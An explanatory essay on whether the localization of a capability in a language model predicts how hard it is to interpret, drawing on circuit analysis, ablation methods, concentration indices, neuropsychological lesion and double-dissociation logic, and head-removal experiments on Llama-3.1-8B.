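# Does the localization of a capability predict how hard it is to interpret?

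## What do "localized" and "interpretable" mean, and how is each measured?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until the network performs well. Because nobody writes the resulting procedures by hand, researchers try to work out afterwards what the weights do. They have almost completely explained a few skills, including how small networks add numbers modulo a fixed number and how language models continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text, called induction. They know far less about how models plan, or about whatever inside a model corresponds to its values.

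One proposed reason is that modular addition and induction may each sit in a few parts of the network, where a researcher can find and analyse them, while planning and values are spread over many. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If spread-out skills are harder to explain, and if honesty, goals and hidden intentions are spread out, then the early successes are weak evidence about the cases that matter most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists distributed computation among the reasons mechanistic analysis scales poorly to large models and complex behaviours, but describes this as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier.

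Whether the proposal is true depends a good deal on what one counts as a part, and on what one counts as an explanation.

### The parts of a language model, and how researchers intervene on them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting values and everything that earlier parts of the model have added, so researchers can study how much each part contributed.

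Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the writing. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and uses them to copy over a transformed version of the information there. MLP layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of values, apply a nonlinear function to each value, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the original size. The intermediate values are the MLP's neurons. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

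A feature is a property of the input or of the upcoming output that the model represents, such as "this name has occurred before". Researchers first hoped to find one feature per neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations (a weighted sum of neurons) and letting the directions overlap. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons with several meanings arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

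A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads.

Researchers need interventions to find the parts of a model that a capability depends on. Ablation, or lesioning, removes a part and measures what the model can no longer do. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the part's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, so they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is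 which but keeps the grammar. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one the model would have had on a different input, to test whether the answer changes accordingly. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations without changing them. A good probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

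If features are directions, a sparse autoencoder is one way to try to learn which directions they are. It encodes an activation vector $h$ as a much longer list of coefficients $z$, then uses them to compute a reconstruction $\hat{h}$, a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, so that only a few directions are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each direction then represents one concept. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features, which gives a readable approximation of the layer. The directions these methods find are partly an artefact of training. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features recur when it is retrained with a different random seed. *MIB*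 (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, tested how well different methods isolate a known variable. Autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, and a supervised search for the right subspace did best.

### Localized in which units?

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) sort interpretability research by the unit it intervenes on. Their main distinction, which is also the one needed here, is between the neurons, heads and layers built into the architecture and directions or subspaces that don't align with any neuron. Researchers can search the first group exhaustively, but the second is infinite, so they have to learn its members with additional methods.

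A skill has component localization if a few heads, neurons or layers carry most of its causal effect. It has subspace localization if a few directions carry the effect, though each direction may span many neurons. A skill can be completely localized in one sense and not at all in the other, as a small example shows.

A variable can be distributed over many neurons and still occupy a single direction in activation space. Suppose a network stores a variable $v$ in two neurons with activations $(\tfrac{3}{5}v, \tfrac{4}{5}v)$, and later layers recover it by adding three fifths of the first activation to four fifths of the second, which gives $\tfrac{9}{25}v + \tfrac{16}{25}v = v$. Setting the first neuron to zero reduces this readout by 36%, and setting the second to zero instead reduces it by 64%. Subtracting only the activations' component along the direction $(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{4}{5})$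 reduces it to zero. If $v$ were spread evenly over a thousand neurons, removing any one of them would reduce the readout by 0.1%, but $v$ would still occupy a single direction.

Superposition complicates this picture. Suppose the same two neurons also store a variable $u$ along $(1, 0)$ and a variable $w$ along $(0, 1)$, which makes three features in two neurons. Whenever $u$ is active, the readout of $v$ picks up an error of $0.6u$. This error does little harm if $u$ and $v$ are rarely active together. But although each feature has its own definite direction, the features are entangled, so deleting the direction of $v$ now also removes 36% of the readout of $u$ and 64% of the readout of $w$.

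Real models contain cases like the toy one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) (the 2026 study) is one such source.

 

In the model studied there, previous-token attention is spread over multiple heads but concentrated in two learned subcomponents of the attention weights. One head puts most of its attention on the preceding token, which looks like a clean case of component localization, but other heads also attend to that token substantially. The two subcomponents carry the behaviour across all the heads involved, and removing one of them destroyed attention to the recent past in every head that had shown it strongly.

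Directions may not be the right unit of analysis either. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence that, in many cases, the units that drive behaviour are products of two vectors, one for a role (such as a place in a sequence) and one for whatever fills it. An analysis that assumes the wrong unit can make orderly structure look disordered.

A computation can be confined to one layer or one token position and still use many components. It may involve every neuron in a single layer, or happen only at the last token and use heads from half the network. Knowing the layer helps in deciding where to look next, but Mueller and colleagues give whole layers little explanatory power, since each one holds many features and plays many causal roles. How small a circuit appears also depends on whether token positions are counted separately. The 26 heads of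 the "Mary and John" circuit are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but the circuit is only 1.1% of the model when counted as pairs of a head and a token position.

### Measuring concentration

Once the unit is fixed, one can ablate each part, record the damage, and ask how unevenly the damage falls. Two indices are enough for most purposes. One is the number of parts whose removal causes 80% of the damage. The other is the participation ratio, which takes the effects $e_i$ of the single parts and computes

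$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

For three parts with effects 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, this gives $1/0.815$, or about 1.2, because one part accounts for 90% of the total effect. Ten equal effects give exactly 10. In the two-neuron example, the ratio is about 1.85 over neurons and 1 over directions.

The indices can disagree. Suppose one head has an effect of 0.5 and fifty others have effects of 0.01 each. The participation ratio is about 3.9, which suggests localization, but it takes 31 heads to reach 80% of the total effect. The ratio helps show whether there is a good place to start, while the count is more useful to someone who wants to explain nearly all of the behaviour.

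*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is also used to measure income inequality. It treats values above 0.6 as good concentration and values below 0.3 as none. The score can depend heavily on whether effects are adjusted for subspace size. One set of effects scored 0.46 as measured but 0.22 after each effect was divided by the size of its subspace, because larger subspaces tend to have larger effects because of their size alone.

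All of these indices are only as accurate as the effects they are calculated from, and redundancy distorts those effects the most. In the "Mary and John" task, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads that had done little before took over the job. Similarly, removing any single MLP layer after the first left performance good, but removing all of them made the task impossible. Measuring the effect of each of these layers separately would have put their importance near zero.

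The remedy is to remove or patch parts in groups. *Representations in Motion* (2026) ranks heads by their individual effects, then patches the top $k$ together, for $k$ from 1 to 30. Patching a handful of these heads recovers most of the effect on behaviour, while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads recovers almost none. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores sets of heads jointly during the search, which can find heads that matter only in combination. There are too many sets to try them all, so a greedy search like this gives an upper bound on how many parts the skill needs.

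The participation ratio is also unreliable when contributions have different signs. Some heads push against the right answer, and if one head contributes 1 and another −0.9, the ratio is 0.006, which is meaningless. Using absolute values, or measuring helpful and harmful contributions separately, avoids this problem.

Finally, repeating the measurement may give a different result. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts heads into those that help a task, those that interfere with it and those that are irrelevant. Across its tasks, 84% of heads counted as helping or interfering in at least one random seed, but only a small fraction did so in every seed. The skill therefore looks widespread or compact depending on whether we count heads that qualify in any seed or only those that qualify in all of them. I wouldn't trust a concentration figure from a single run.

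### Five degrees of success

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. The "or" covers a lot of ground. For comparing capabilities it helps to separate five achievements:

- Locating: ablation or patching shows which parts a behaviour depends on.
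- Reading out: a probe recovers a property from the activations, for instance whether a statement is true.
- Steering: an intervention changes the behaviour in the intended way.
- Explaining: there is a stated algorithm whose steps match parts of the network, and it predicts the results of new interventions.
- Predicting: the explanation tells people what the model will do on inputs that played no role in finding it.

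Researchers don't have to achieve these in order. They can steer a model without having located the mechanism, because the place where an intervention works may be only a control point upstream or downstream of the computation. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. A single direction can switch refusal on and off, but other structures that also matter for it may remain unidentified. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats locating and steering as separate stages with separate methods.

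For circuits, Wang and colleagues defined "explained" using three tests. $F(C)$ is the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one when only the circuit $C$ is running, and $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the whole model.

A circuit $C$ is faithful if it alone scores about as well as the full model $M$, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Their circuit reached 87% of the model's score.

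Completeness requires the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. This test can reveal redundancy that faithfulness misses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit will be perfectly faithful, but it will fail the completeness test because the model can still do the task with the second circuit when the first is removed.

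Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unneeded parts. For each part $p$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other parts such that removing $p$ after removing $K$ causes a large change in $F$, measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{p\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$.

The circuit did well on faithfulness, and every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of little more than 1% of the original score. The completeness results were mixed. Tests on randomly chosen subsets and whole classes of heads revealed no serious gap, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original score, so the explanation left out something the model uses. The circuit still led to a correct prediction about new inputs. Since it relies on detecting the repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should disrupt it.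 On such sentences, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. The researchers who found the circuit concede that someone could have thought of those sentences without it.

Faithfulness also offers another way to measure concentration. Mueller and colleagues rescale it so that 0 means no better than a fully ablated model and 1 means as good as the intact one. They then plot it against circuit size, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and use the area under the curve to rank methods of finding circuits. One could also use these curves to compare capabilities, if the method is held fixed. A curve that rises early would indicate a concentrated skill, but a late rise could mean either that the skill is spread out or that the method missed a compact circuit.

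### What the thesis would have to show

To test whether localization predicts difficulty, researchers need to measure how concentrated a skill is before anyone has explained it. Otherwise the claim risks being true by definition. Explaining a skill means matching its steps to parts of the model, and researchers who succeed have usually found units in which the skill looks compact. Previous-token attention, for example, looked spread out until someone found the right subcomponents. If "localized" means "compact in some unit", then every explained skill is localized, and an unexplained one may be localized in units nobody has found yet. Measuring localization over heads and neurons avoids this problem, because those components are known in advance. But the two-neuron example casts doubt on this version of the claim, since a variable can be spread over neurons and still be simple.

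Difficulty also has to mean the same thing for each capability being compared. Finding the full algorithm for modular addition is a different achievement from finding a steering direction for honesty. A fair test would use the same scale to compare how far researchers got with each capability, for similar effort and in similar models, and how much of the behaviour they left unexplained.

Localization must also predict interpretability. Concentrated skills should be easier to explain than spread-out ones of similar complexity, and there should be few skills that depend on a handful of attention heads but remain unexplained, or that involve thousands of neurons but have been explained. If concentration causes simplicity rather than merely accompanying it, forcing a skill into fewer parts should make it easier to explain. The conclusion about alignment also requires that honesty, goals and values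 are spread out when measured in whichever unit turns out to matter.

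## What can a lesion or a double dissociation show about how a system works?

Neuroscientists were arguing about localization more than a century before anyone trained a language model, and they studied it in people who had lost part of their brain to injury or disease. If a patient loses one ability and keeps the others, the damaged tissue probably had something to do with the lost ability. Researchers who ablate parts of language models rely on the same reasoning, and neuroscientists have already found many of the ways it can go wrong.

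### The size of a lesion and its place

In 1861 the physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but could barely produce any. He found damage in the left frontal lobe, and after similar cases, he concluded that speaking depended on that area. In the 1870s Carl Wernicke described patients with roughly the opposite problem. They spoke fluently but made little sense, and they could not follow what others said. Their damage was further back, in the temporal lobe.

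Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who trained rats and then destroyed parts of their cortex, doubted that learned skills generally had a specific location there. He argued for mass action, the claim that the harm to a skill depends on how much cortex an animal loses rather than which part, and for equipotentiality, the claim that the parts of an area are interchangeable, so the surviving parts can do the work of the lost ones. Davies (2010), a philosopher who defends the lesion method, quotes some of Lashley's figures in *Double Dissociation*. Rats that had learned a complex maze did badly after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was. A simpler maze habit survived the loss of up to half the cortex. But Lashley also reported a skill with a definite location. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark after damage to the area striata, the part of the cortex that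 receives visual signals, but not after damage elsewhere.

So Lashley thought that some functions depend on a small area of the cortex and others on the whole cortex.

The maze result is also weaker evidence for interchangeable tissue than it looks. A rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and its memory of earlier turns. If each of these has its own patch of cortex, a large lesion anywhere will remove something the rat was using, and bigger lesions will remove more. Lesions can therefore have the same effect on a skill that draws on many specialised parts as on one spread evenly over identical parts.

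### Single and double dissociations

In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber distinguished two easily confused questions, whether an ability depends on only one brain area and whether that area serves only that ability. For example, an area might be necessary for reading simply because it is necessary for almost every ability.

In Teuber's example, damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination. If the same damage leaves discrimination by touch intact, this is a single dissociation. It doesn't establish that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because the visual task may just be more easily disrupted. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, because walking also needs the knee but puts less strain on it.

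Teuber's remedy was to look for a lesion somewhere else with the reverse effect. In a double dissociation, patient A fails the visual task and passes the touch task, while patient B passes the visual task and fails the touch task. A's failure on the visual task suggests that the task depends on an area that includes A's lesion, and B's success suggests that this area does not extend to B's lesion. B's failure on the touch task makes it hard to argue that the touch task is merely easier.

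From the 1960s on, cognitive neuropsychologists used this logic to identify the components of the mind, wherever they were in the brain, so they dropped Teuber's requirement that the lesions be in different sites. They had an early success with memory. According to the dominant theory, information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. This fitted the patient HM, who could still repeat back six digits after surgeons removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. It did not fit the patient KF, who learned new pairs of words normally but, given two digits, could recall only the first. When Elizabeth Warrington first told Tim Shallice about KF, whose case they later published together, he told her that the combination was theoretically impossible.

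A single dissociation can be strong evidence against a theory that rules it out, as KF's is in this example. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) makes the same point about models of reading.

The most debated pair of patients, KT and WB, had different problems with reading aloud. KT read 100% of regular words and non-words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words (Bullinaria, 2005, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*). The usual explanation is that people have two routes from print to speech. One looks up whole words, which is how a reader knows that "pint" does not rhyme with "mint". The other converts letters to sounds by rule, which is how a reader can pronounce "slint" without ever having seen it. Damage to the lookup route would give KT's pattern, and damage to the rule route would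 give WB's.

### One resource that looks like two

Shallice showed in 1988 that a pair of opposite deficits can come from a single system. For example, two tasks might both depend on one resource, such as the number of working neurons in some area. Scores on task 1 are proportional to how much of the resource remains. Patients do task 2 perfectly as long as more than half remains and fail it completely below that. Patient A, with 70% left, would then do worse on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B, with 30% left, would do worse on task 2 than on task 1.

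| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (70% left) | 70 | 100 |
| Patient B (30% left) | 30 | 0 |

Patient A is better at task 2 than at task 1, and the reverse is true of patient B. Someone comparing each patient's two scores would see opposite deficits and might infer two systems, although there is only one. Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts.

As a safeguard, he also compares the patients with each other and requires each to beat the other on one of the tasks. In the table, A beats B on both, so the pair fails the test. To see why the test works, let $f_1(r)$ and $f_2(r)$ be the scores on the two tasks when an amount $r$ of the resource remains, and suppose that more of the resource never lowers either score. If $r_A > r_B$, then $f_1(r_A) \geq f_1(r_B)$ and $f_2(r_A) \geq f_2(r_B)$, whatever the shapes of the two curves, so B cannot beat A on either task. A single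 resource of this kind therefore cannot explain a crossover, in which each patient beats the other on one task.

A double dissociation needs reliable differences between scores. Davies notes that it isn't enough for each patient to score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other, because a score just above the cut-off may not differ reliably from one just below. The difference between KT and WB on non-words is large enough, since KT read 100% of them correctly and WB read none. WB also did better than KT on irregular words, if WB read these about as well as real words in general.

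A crossover still doesn't prove that each task has a system of its own. Suppose there are two components, with amounts $r_1$ and $r_2$ remaining, and that both tasks use both of them:

$$\text{task 1} = 0.8\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2, \qquad \text{task 2} = 0.2\,r_1 + 0.8\,r_2.$$

A patient with $r_1 = 100$ and $r_2 = 25$ scores 85 and 40 on the two tasks, and a patient with the opposite damage scores 40 and 85. This is a clean crossover, even though both tasks use both components and differ only in how heavily they depend on each.

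The parts specific to each task can also be tiny. Chater imagines someone trying to work out the structure of the digestive system from allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. People digest both foods in the same way apart from some subtle chemistry, so it would be a mistake to infer two separate systems. A double dissociation indicates that two tasks differ somewhere, but it doesn't show how much they share.

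A double dissociation can also arise in a system with no discrete parts. Shallice's example is two patients with blind spots in different places. One can see at 9° from the centre of gaze but not at 15°, and the other has the reverse pattern. This is a perfect double dissociation, but the visual cortex is a continuous map, without separate modules for 9° and 15°.

### Lesions in artificial networks

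Studying more patients won't reveal how often it is wrong to infer modules from the effects of brain damage, because nobody knows how a patient's brain is really organised. Psychologists therefore turned to small artificial neural networks, which they could train on a task, damage in any way they liked and inspect.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs on 224 patterns that followed a rule, which was to copy the input, and 32 exceptions, in which it also had to flip the last three digits. Cutting one connection between the input and the hidden layer caused errors on 0.4% of the rule patterns and 50% of the exceptions. Cutting a different one caused errors on 41.5% of the rule patterns and none of the exceptions. The two cuts produced a double dissociation even though nobody had divided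 the network into a rule system and an exception system.

Whether damage produced a double dissociation depended on the size of the network. In a small network, a single connection can matter so much to some outputs that it in effect becomes a small module. Bullinaria and Chater reported in 1995 that in larger networks, where each connection contributes only a little, the double dissociations became single ones, with damage impairing exceptions before rules and not the reverse.

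Bullinaria explains why. Items that follow a rule push the weights in the same direction during training, while exceptions push against them. After training, the total input to an output unit is therefore further past the threshold for a correct answer on rule items than on exceptions. Suppose the unit needs an input of 2.2, and gets 8 on a rule item and 3 on an exception. Damage spread evenly over a large network roughly multiplies both inputs by the fraction of connections that survive. The exception fails once about 27% of the connections are gone, but the rule item doesn't fail until about 72% are gone. No amount of this damage makes the rule item fail while the exception survives. Bullinaria found that networks behave this smoothly only when they have tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for the task.

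In the same year, however, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reported a double dissociation in a network with no separable components. The network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from a word's spelling to an approximate meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections refined this into the exact meaning. All words used both. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from spelling to the hidden layer badly impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from meaning to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

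This happened because the network represented concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract ones, and those features occurred together more reliably. Concrete words therefore depended more on the clean-up loop and less on the first approximation. Both deficits occur in real patients. Bullinaria cites CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. These two patients pass Shallice's crossover test, but Plaut's network shows that such a pattern does not require separate stores for concrete and abstract words.

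Bullinaria later argued that the 1995 results do not conflict. Plaut damaged two places that do different jobs, and each place on its own behaves as Bullinaria and Chater would expect. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the two places modules, and Bullinaria suggests that everyone would be less confused if they stopped using the word. This seems right, but the two sets of connections, though separable, don't correspond to the two kinds of word.

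Bullinaria also found an exception to his earlier conclusion. If irregular items appear about 30 times as often as regular ones during training, the advantage of frequency roughly balances the advantage of regularity. Certain amounts of damage to hidden units and to connections then produce a crossover even in a large, fully distributed network. The balance has to be quite exact, but it is not absurd for language, because rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular over time, leaving mostly common ones.

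Malharin and colleagues recently repeated Plaut's experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each and damaged the copies at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning left most copies worse at abstract words but some worse at concrete ones. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer caused only concrete-word deficits. They count it as a double dissociation whenever some damaged copies are worse at one kind of word and others are worse at the other. This standard is weaker than Shallice's, so the result is better evidence that opposite deficits arise easily than that damage to one place can produce a true crossover.

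Opposite deficits can also arise when something goes wrong while a network is learning. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained one network to put English verbs into the past tense. When 80% of its connections were missing from the start, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. When its connections were intact but its training examples often lacked the regular ending, as if a child could not hear the final sound of "liked", it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. Each version did better than the other on one kind of verb, although an undamaged network handles both kinds perfectly with a single mechanism. Shallice's test can rule out different amounts of one kind of damage as the explanation, but not two kinds of damage to one system.

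### When damage changes the parts that survive

All of these inferences assume that after a lesion, the undamaged components go on working as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and criticised neuropsychologists for relying on it. If the parts of a brain constantly influence one another, there is little reason to expect the assumption to hold.

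Suppose a unit needs a total input of 1 to become active, and it gets 0.7 from the senses and 0.5 from a neighbour. If a lesion destroys the neighbour, the unit's input drops to 0.7 and it becomes inactive, even though it is undamaged. A researcher who sees the functions of both units disappear may wrongly conclude that the destroyed tissue performed both.

A lesion can also make a part seem less important than it is when something else takes over, as the backup heads did in the "Mary and John" circuit. In Chater's example, someone who normally uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit will stop writing after injuring that hand, but can pick fruit with the left. After a leg injury, the same person can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The two tasks normally use the same limbs, and they show a double dissociation only because the available substitutes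 differ.

Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) objected that Farah's treatment of locality was not rigorous enough for anyone to evaluate her claims. Plaut's objection is in the title of his reply, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994). Neuropsychologists usually state a more modest assumption, that damage can remove components but cannot add new ones. Under this assumption, patients can still use their surviving components in new ways, so a patient who succeeds at a task may not be doing it the way healthy people do.

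### Lesions in a microprocessor

Perhaps the cleanest test of the lesion method is to use it on a machine that engineers already understand completely. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They forced each of its 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, of Space Invaders and of Pitfall.

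They found 1,565 transistors whose lesion had no effect and 1,560 whose lesion stopped every game. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped just one. A transistor whose lesion stops only Donkey Kong and another whose lesion stops only Space Invaders would satisfy Teuber's definition of a double dissociation, including his requirement of separate sites, even though no part of the chip specialises in either game. The transistors make up general-purpose circuits such as adders, and the games are programs that the chip reads from memory. The most likely explanation for the selective effects is that one game's opening instructions use an operation that the others' do not.

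The lesions correctly show that booting Donkey Kong depends on those transistors and that booting the other games doesn't. But they don't show that the transistors are there specifically for Donkey Kong. Lesions that seem harmless are just as easy to misread, since a transistor may be essential to something that happens after the first frame.

A chip should in most ways be easier to study with lesions than a brain. It is deterministic, it has one type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording could destroy any transistor without damaging its neighbours. They acknowledge that brains have far more redundancy and that evolution did not lay them out as engineers lay out a processor, and they warn against generalising too freely. They argue that whole games were the wrong tasks, and that lesions would have been much more informative if they had been able to make the processor repeat a single arithmetic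 operation. The same applies to the maze, which also requires many abilities.

### A dissociation as evidence

Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was what one needed for "conclusive proof". If neuropsychologists had really depended on that, the networks would have finished off their method. Davies argues that they never did. On his account a double dissociation is ordinary scientific evidence. It favours whichever theory makes it more probable, and researchers have to weigh it against everything else they know. If $T_2$ is a theory with two routes, $T_1$ a theory with one, and $D$ the double dissociation, then

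$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

Suppose other evidence makes a single route ten times as probable as two routes, and the dissociation is five times as probable under two routes as under one. After the dissociation is taken into account, a single route is still twice as probable as two, down from ten times.

Network studies can help estimate the terms in this equation. Davies describes a simulation by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses and then lesioned it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. In 126 of the damaged networks, performance on regular verbs stayed at 95% of normal or higher, while performance on irregular verbs fell to half or less. One network showed the reverse pattern. The chance that two damaged networks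 drawn at random form a double dissociation is therefore about $2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720}$, or 1.3 in a million, the figure Davies gives for $P(D \mid T_1)$.

That doesn't rule out a single route, because neuropsychologists publish striking cases rather than drawing patients at random. An earlier study of the same kind, *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000), describes such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve, and anyone who sees enough patients will eventually see some from both tails. Plaut had raised a similar worry about single-case studies after finding that lesions of the same size varied widely in their effects on his own network.

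The frequency of each deficit and the location of the damage are better evidence. In Plunkett and Bandelow's network, one deficit was more than a hundred times as common as its opposite, but a more even split would be unsurprising if there were two separate routes. If patients with one deficit consistently have damage in one place and patients with the opposite deficit have it in another, random variation is a poor explanation. This is a good reason to restore the requirement about lesion sites that cognitive neuropsychologists had dropped.

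### Separability without an algorithm

Lesions can show that two abilities are separable if researchers account carefully enough for crossovers, selection and compensation. Separable abilities depend on different things, or on the same things to different degrees, so damage can remove one and largely spare the other. Showing this is a discovery when a theory had implied otherwise, as with KF's memory. Lesions provide much weaker evidence about what the things underlying each ability do.

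The long dispute over reading aloud illustrates the gap. Max Coltheart and his colleagues built a computer model with the two routes described above, one for looking up words and one for applying rules. David Plaut, Mark Seidenberg and others built networks with two different pathways. One goes directly from spelling to sound and learns regular words, non-words and many irregular words together, with no explicit rules. The other goes through meaning. Because the meaning pathway helps with irregular words, the direct pathway doesn't have to learn all of them, so damage to the meaning pathway makes some irregular words hard to read. Both models have separable parts and can account for patients who lose the ability to read irregular words and for patients who lose the ability to read non-words, but the models differ in the procedure each part carries out.

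Researchers have also tested the two models against other patients. Coltheart's group points to people who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read irregular words normally, which is hard to explain with a model in which meaning supports that kind of reading. Defenders of the networks answer that people differ in how well their direct pathway had learned to work without meaning, and Coltheart calls this answer circular. But throughout this argument, researchers have used lesions to test algorithms that someone had already worked out by other means. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have looked for an adder in their chip if they had known that microprocessors contain them.

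## Which abilities come apart when parts of a language model are removed?

Researchers can remove any part of a language model, test the damaged model on as many tasks as they like, then put the part back and remove another. Neuropsychologists can't choose where a patient's brain is damaged, or undo the damage. But model researchers can't test every combination of removed parts. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 1,024 attention heads, and there are more than nine trillion ways to remove five of them.

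### Finding the heads that a skill depends on

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found a search that needs only 100 to 200 tests per skill in this model, once they have settled how many heads to remove at a time. Each test removes a small random group of heads, about 20 in the search for mathematics heads, by setting their outputs to zero. It then records the damaged model's accuracy on 100 problems. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if test $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_j$ be the change in accuracy from removing head $j$. If the effects of the heads add up, the result of test $i$ is

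$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model. A hundred tests give a hundred equations for 1,024 unknowns, so many different solutions fit. Bair and colleagues assume that most heads don't matter for the skill, and choose the $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2M}\,\|y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x\|_1,$$

where $M$ is the number of tests. The last term favours solutions with few non-zero effects, as the similar term does in a sparse autoencoder. The five heads with the most negative effects count as the heads for that skill. A greedy search, which tries every remaining head at each of five steps, takes 5,120 tests and did only slightly more damage (55.4 points on the mathematics test against 48.4).

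The assumption that effects add up fails when heads can replace each other. Suppose either of two heads can support a skill, so the skill disappears only if both are removed. If each test removes 2% of the heads, about one test in 2,500 will remove both, and a hundred tests will almost certainly not include one that does. The method is therefore best at finding heads that have no substitute.

Removing five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 40.6 percentage points from 78.5%. Its average score on four general tests of language and knowledge fell by only 1.0 point. Removing five code heads lowered its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by 11.7 points from 58.4%, and its general average by 0.7. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points and the MBPP score by 1.2. Swearing was the most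 concentrated skill. In one run, removing a single head eliminated 82% of the swear words the model produced when asked for them.

Five heads is not a natural cutoff, though, because the losses were growing again when the removals stopped. Bair and colleagues describe the damage as levelling off after the first few heads, but in the run they break down by head, the five removals lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. Four versions of the search found the same two heads for GSM8K and the same single head each for code, swearing and rhyming, but differed on most of the others. The heads are also necessary but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only a skill's own heads and removed most of the rest, the model did poorly, so much of the computation happens elsewhere.

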